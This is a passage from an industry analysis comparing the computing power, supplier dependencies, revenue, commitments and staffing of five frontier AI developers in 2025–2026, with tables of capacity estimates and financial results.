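All five developers have enough chips, money and researchers to train a frontier model, but they differ in how they get the chips and money. Google and Meta own their chips and can pay for research out of advertising profits. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their computing power, and two of Anthropic's suppliers, Google and SpaceX, sell competing models. OpenAI spent more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

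### Computing power in use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each developer uses for research, training and serving customers. The estimates are in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do as many 8-bit calculations per second as the chips the developer uses. Most of the 2024 figures and the names of the owners come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

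| Developer | End of 2024, thousands | End of 2025, thousands | 90% range, end of 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386 | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 4.5-fold | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 420 | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 3.8-fold | Google |
| Anthropic | 209 | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 5.7-fold | Amazon, Google |
| Meta | 248 | 996 | 606–1,638 | 4.0-fold | Meta |
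| xAI | 203 | 615 | 551–700 | 3.0-fold | xAI, now SpaceX |

At the end of 2024 the best-equipped developer had about twice as much computing power as the worst-equipped. A year later it had 2.8 times as much. Over that year Anthropic rose from 54% to 68% of OpenAI's capacity, while xAI fell from 53% to 35%.

The estimates for OpenAI and xAI are the most reliable, because both companies have disclosed their capacity. For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, compared with OpenAI's 1.9. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, and Kim's *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors* describes how it used the comparison. But Anthropic's reported spending on rented computing in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, which suggests a larger gap than the memo does. Epoch thinks cheaper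 chips, or growth late in the year, could explain why the two comparisons differ.

The computing totals probably overstate OpenAI's advantage in research, because OpenAI also has to serve around a billion users. Serving customers took about half of its capacity in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training.

Differences of this size do not explain who was ahead. The scaling formula in "Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth" predicts that a developer with Meta's share of OpenAI's capacity would be about two and a half months behind, and one with xAI's share nearly five. On 31 December 2025, Meta was 15.6 months behind on the ECI and xAI was 8.5 months behind. Meta had about 60% more computing power than xAI but a much weaker public model. Anthropic, with about two thirds of OpenAI's capacity, caught up with it or moved slightly ahead within six months.

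### Spare capacity and plans for growth

DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory could get far more computing power without buying more chips. Google owns the equivalent of about five million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI. About 3.4 million were running at the end of 2025, and DeepMind used slightly less than half of them. The rest served cloud customers and other Google products. If DeepMind had used all 3.4 million, it would have had about twice as much computing power as OpenAI, an advantage equivalent to around three months by the same formula.

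Meta had about as many chips in operation as OpenAI's whole supply, but it used roughly half of them to select posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. The rough balance between the laboratories therefore depends partly on how Google and Meta divide their chips, which either company could change within a budget cycle. So far, Google has rented chips to DeepMind's competitors through its cloud business instead of reserving them for DeepMind. Its chief financial officer said that the cloud business would get just over half of Google's machine-learning capacity in 2026.

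Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. The five frontier developers used only about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, roughly 30% of the world total as estimated from Google's share. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* reached a similar conclusion. A well-funded newcomer could in principle rent some of the rest, though its owners have other uses for much of it.

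All five expect rapid growth:

- OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Since chips are also improving, Epoch expects its capacity to more than triple.
- Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, which puts the growth of its spending at fourfold a year. A funding announcement carried by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists agreements for up to five gigawatts from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Together that is seven times what Anthropic had at the end of 2025.
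- Broadcom also makes Google's own chips, called TPUs. In the third quarter it shipped two million H100 equivalents of them, more than DeepMind was using for everything at the end of 2025, though some will go to Google's cloud customers.
- Meta planned to install seven gigawatts in 2026 and to double that to 14 in 2027, according to an internal memo that Bu cites from Reuters. These figures cover the whole company, including its advertising systems.
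- SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100 equivalents in mid-2026, with 1.1 million left for xAI after rentals. Epoch expects its larger site, Colossus 2, to reach 1.8 million by early 2027, but Google has rented about 280,000 of SpaceX's total.

If these plans hold, OpenAI will have more than five million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026 and xAI probably no more than 1.5 million. xAI's capacity would then fall below 30% of OpenAI's.

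### Suppliers that are also rivals

Anthropic buys computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. It warned in its stock market filing that suppliers could put their own needs first, and that the three cloud companies among them could learn from its orders how its business runs. Forlini (2026) notes in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that all three have also invested in Anthropic and use its models. Anthropic has promised to make at least $475 billion in cloud purchases, including at least $389.9 billion from these four suppliers, according to Kahn (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

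Google's 13.4% stake in Anthropic would be worth about $160 billion if the company were valued at $1.2 trillion. The shares carry no votes. Anthropic says they generally become voting shares when sold to an unrelated buyer, but the founders' special share would still outweigh them on ordinary matters. Google's influence over Anthropic therefore comes much more from supplying chips than from owning shares.

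Rival developers rent computing power from one another. Besides supplying Anthropic, Google has a $10 billion cloud contract with Meta, and it began renting 110,000 chips from SpaceX in October 2026 for $920 million a month. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX covers all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI built to train Grok, and part of Colossus 2. xAI still had almost twice as much capacity in mid-2026 as six months earlier, and it released a much stronger model that summer. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* was therefore too harsh in treating the deal as proof that xAI had become too unimportant to use its own data centre.

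SpaceX rents out spare chips, and the income helps pay for xAI's attempts to catch up. Most of it comes from two of xAI's competitors, with Anthropic paying $1.25 billion a month and Google $920 million. A startup called Reflection AI pays another $150 million a month, which brings the total to nearly $28 billion a year.

OpenAI depends less on direct competitors. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave own most of the chips it uses, and none of them has a model near the frontier. Its greater risk is that it may not be able to pay for its computing power. In April, Axios cited a report that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, had privately questioned whether the company could fund its future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster.

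### What would follow if a supplier withdrew

Of Anthropic's computing suppliers, SpaceX could leave most easily. SpaceX disclosed in its stock market filing, quoted by Willison (2026), that either side could end their May agreements on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reported the same term. Anthropic has since signed further deals that raise the most it could pay SpaceX to $120.5 billion through 2029, and these later contracts may be harder to end.

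A 90-day notice period is short because Anthropic orders computing power 12 to 18 months before it can use it. If SpaceX withdrew, Anthropic might have to wait 9 to 15 months for a replacement, unless another supplier had chips to spare.

Colossus 1 made up about a sixth of Anthropic's computing capacity in mid-2026, assuming the only other growth that year was the 200,000 H100 equivalents that Epoch estimates Amazon added. By the scaling formula, losing that sixth would set Anthropic back about one month. But at full price the SpaceX deal costs $3.75 billion a quarter, more than a third of Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter. If that fraction is a better estimate of Colossus 1's share of capacity, the setback would be about two months.

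Amazon's withdrawal would do more damage. Epoch estimates that Amazon's Trainium chips made up about half of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025, so losing them would have set Anthropic back three months at once, and further with each month that rivals kept growing. Amazon would also suffer, since Anthropic was using around 58% of Amazon's installed Trainium2 chips, and neither company could quickly replace the other.

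If Anthropic lost many of its chips, the effect on customers might matter more than the direct effect on research. Anthropic has told investors that demand already exceeds its supply, so it would have to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. Most customers could switch to another developer at once, and the lost revenue would make it harder for Anthropic to pay its remaining suppliers.

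Anthropic protects itself in two ways. Its software runs on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, so it can use whichever are available. It has also begun to lease chips directly and place them in data centres that partners run for it, a plan it calls Anthropic Direct. The leases will cost $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest. However, Forlini reports that Broadcom, Google and Amazon may together provide up to $77 billion of financing. Anthropic would need Google and Amazon less as cloud suppliers but would still rely on them for credit.

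### Revenue and losses

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported that OpenAI's growth had recovered after a slower period. The table compares OpenAI's third quarter with Anthropic's, mostly using figures from Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. The adjusted results exclude share-based pay.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
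|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | Almost 50% | 47% |
| Adjusted operating margin | −109% | 15% |
| Adjusted operating result | −$10.9 billion | About $2.5 billion |
| Operating result including pay in shares | About −$13.5 billion | −$0.57 billion |

OpenAI's last figure adds the $2.6 billion of share-based pay reported in Jinrongjie's *OpenAI's quarterly revenue jumps almost 50% to $10 billion, but losses keep growing* (2026). On this basis, its loss was 24 times Anthropic's. The adjusted margins give a better comparison than this ratio, because Anthropic's loss was close to zero. On that measure, OpenAI lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue, and Anthropic made 15 cents.

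When Amazon or Google sells access to Claude, Anthropic counts the whole sale as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partners' sales. OpenAI estimated in early 2026 that its accounting method would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 25%. The same reduction would lower Anthropic's third-quarter revenue to $12.4 billion, still above OpenAI's $10 billion.

Free users account for only a small part of OpenAI's losses. Bu reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that each of more than 900 million free users costs OpenAI about $0.70 a month. That comes to $1.9 billion a quarter, less than a fifth of the adjusted loss. Computing is a much larger expense. OpenAI plans to spend $50 billion on it in 2026, more than twice its revenue of about $22 billion in the first nine months.

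Anthropic's finances are stronger but worse than some expected. SemiAnalysis had forecast an operating profit of more than $1 billion for the third quarter, but Anthropic made a small loss. It earned a little over $2 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter, and Epoch's figure implies about $1.70 for the third. The SpaceX rent, which reached its full rate only after June, could account for much of the drop.

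Google, Meta and SpaceX do not publish separate accounts for their AI laboratories, but some of their spending is visible. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025, and $5.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026, on a category that consists mainly of shared AI research. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, so the two companies probably spent similar amounts that year. Meta planned to invest up to $145 billion in AI infrastructure in 2026, supported by an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the expected AI investment of the largest cloud and data-centre companies at nearly $700 billion for the year.

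### Commitments and access to capital

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $895 billion. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains why they differ. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $265.6 billion of fixed purchase commitments and $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. Later agreements added about $245 billion, and Anthropic also expects to buy $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. Some of these categories overlap, so adding them all would count some obligations twice.

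Anthropic's income is far less certain. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and that many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice. This freedom to switch helps developers catch up, but it also puts their revenue at risk if they fall behind. In June, Anthropic had only about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue, less than two months of sales at the third-quarter rate.

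Investors have given Anthropic a large reserve. Mowshowitz says that before its November share sale, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion. Pejic (2026) reports in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that the sale and a private placement brought in another $107 billion. The reserve could therefore be close to $240 billion, minus whatever went to selling shareholders or has been spent since. If Anthropic's computing costs kept growing fourfold a year, from almost $40 billion a year now, that money alone would cover them for about 19 months. Anthropic therefore still needs more revenue soon, even after the largest share sale in history.

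OpenAI has committed to about $750 billion of future computing, according to Parekh, who puts its private valuation at $1.25 trillion. Pejic calls the same figure a reduced target and argues that a public offering would probably value the company at less. Investors have reason to be cautious about OpenAI's forecasts. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October the company put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

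Price cuts helped OpenAI's revenue recover in the third quarter, according to a Bloomberg report that Dina cites. OpenAI can keep cutting prices only while investors cover its losses. If the cuts force Anthropic to lower its prices, they could lead to the fierce price competition that discourages followers in Budd and colleagues' model.

### Market shares

Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Pejic takes this figure from Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic and so an interest in the result. Epoch agrees with Menlo's ranking for 2025 (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google) but does not accept its percentages at face value.

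The figure also covers only one way of selling AI. It leaves out subscriptions such as ChatGPT's, and much of the AI that Google sells to businesses comes bundled with its office software and cloud services. OpenAI's position may be changing. Jinrongjie quotes Brockman as saying OpenAI's business sales doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half its revenue.

### Staff and the spread of methods

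Researchers carry knowledge between the five developers when they change jobs, and California law makes this easy. The state has refused to enforce most non-compete agreements since 1872, so an employee can leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic the next week. Trade secret law forbids taking documents or code, but employees still remember which experiments failed. The California rule does not protect DeepMind's staff in London, where courts can enforce reasonable non-compete terms.

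Meta used both money and computing power to recruit researchers. In 2025, Zuckerberg made very large offers and promised his new laboratory "by far the greatest compute per researcher". By July 2026, SemiAnalysis judged that Meta had recovered from the disruption of rebuilding its whole team. That disruption, which came from hiring on such a large scale, helps explain why Meta's spending took so long to produce results.

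Good researchers also do not guarantee a well-run organisation. About two weeks after that favourable report, SemiAnalysis published *Meta's Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026), which describes too many middle managers and expensive mistakes in acquisitions and hardware.

Keeping staff also depends on financial conditions. OpenAI's share-based pay in the third quarter equalled about a quarter of its revenue. If its valuation fell, those shares would be worth less, and OpenAI would have to pay more in cash or risk losing people. A loss of funding could therefore leave it with fewer researchers as well as fewer chips. Anthropic's employees have a different reason to leave, because a public listing makes it easier to sell their shares and start their own companies.

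There is no direct measure of how long methods take to spread, but the time developers take to catch up suggests an upper limit. Google took about six months to match OpenAI's reasoning models, and open-weight models are also about six months behind in cybersecurity. These delays include the time needed to obtain chips, train a model and release it, so the ideas probably spread faster. The delays may also differ for reasons unrelated to secrecy, such as a developer choosing to work on something else first.

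Researchers who change employers may find it harder to take their knowledge with them as AI does more of the research. Epoch reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently been doubling about every month. A researcher who leaves can remember a method but cannot take the old employer's unreleased models or the chips that ran them, so staff moves may do less to keep rivals close.

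### Two companies or three

In the second half of 2026, analysts who had access to many of the same facts named different groups of leaders.

| Reading | Date | Leading companies | Resource that weighs most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | July | Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic | Growth in computing power, with data and talent |
| Parekh | 26 November | Anthropic, OpenAI | Current models and business size |
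| Pejic | 4 December | Anthropic, Google | Access to capital |

SemiAnalysis argued that a frontier model needs data, talent and computing power, and that Meta was the only large technology company or new laboratory on course to be excellent in all three. Its forecast that Meta would overtake Google by January 2027 has looked doubtful since Google recovered in the autumn. SemiAnalysis's forecast for computing power could still prove right, because Meta can buy chips faster than it can use them to build a better model.

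Parekh began with the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, which shared first place on the ECI in late November at about 174 points. He then compared the two companies' revenue, valuations, prices and commitments, and found them nearly level. His revenue comparison slightly favors OpenAI, because he compared Anthropic's current revenue rate of $81 billion with the $70 billion that OpenAI was expected to reach. He also treated computing commitments as a strength, although each company has promised to spend about 11 times the yearly revenue he gives for it. This kind of comparison leaves out Google because DeepMind has no share price or revenue of its own.

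Pejic expected OpenAI to fall behind because it would struggle to raise money after Anthropic's share sale. Google can fund research with income from its other businesses, and it owns chips, cloud services and products with billions of users. The forecast is about funding and provides little evidence about the current quality of OpenAI's models, which were tied for first place a week earlier. It also depends on the claim that cash often translates "linearly" into better models. The diminishing returns in Gundlach and colleagues' formula and the failure of Llama 4 count against that claim.

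Anthropic is the only company included in all three readings, and xAI is in none. The readings differ mostly in the period they consider. OpenAI belongs in the leading group on present scores, but its place becomes less certain the longer it has to rely on new investment. Meta's case depends on the assumption that its resources will matter more later than they have so far.

### Lasting and reversible supports

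The next table sorts the resources that keep the developers close by how easily they could disappear.

| Support | Likely to last? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement of staff in California | Yes | The law is old and applies in good times and bad |
| Spread of methods | Mostly | People and publications carry ideas, but automated research could make them harder to copy |
| Advertising profits at Google and Meta | Yes | They do not depend on AI investors |
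| Willingness to spend those profits on frontier models | No | Managers and controlling owners can change their minds |
| Access to several suppliers and kinds of chips | Partly | Anthropic can use four chip families, but new capacity takes over a year to arrive |
| Amazon's supply to Anthropic | Partly | Both sides would lose heavily, and the contracts are large |
| SpaceX's supply to Anthropic | No | The May agreements allow 90 days' notice |
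| Anthropic's revenue | Partly | Demand is high, but many customers can leave at once |
| OpenAI's outside funding | No | Its losses exceed its revenue |

Even the richest companies can decide to stop spending on AI development, because their chips have other uses. SemiAnalysis notes that Meta could rent out much more capacity if its AI laboratory failed. SpaceX already rents out capacity. A rental market for spare chips reduces the sunk costs that Sutton's theory describes, which makes the race easier to enter and to leave. An owner who can earn billions by renting chips to Anthropic has less reason to keep paying for a laboratory in fourth or fifth place.

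A general fall in AI investment would hurt OpenAI most. Google and Meta could keep investing if they chose to, and Anthropic has enough cash to adjust its plans. If OpenAI had to give up part of its computing capacity, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave would look for other customers, probably at lower prices. Surviving rivals could then expand cheaply, though Anthropic would still owe the higher prices in its long contracts. Google and Meta would gain the most, because they could rent at the new prices and pay with income from their other businesses.
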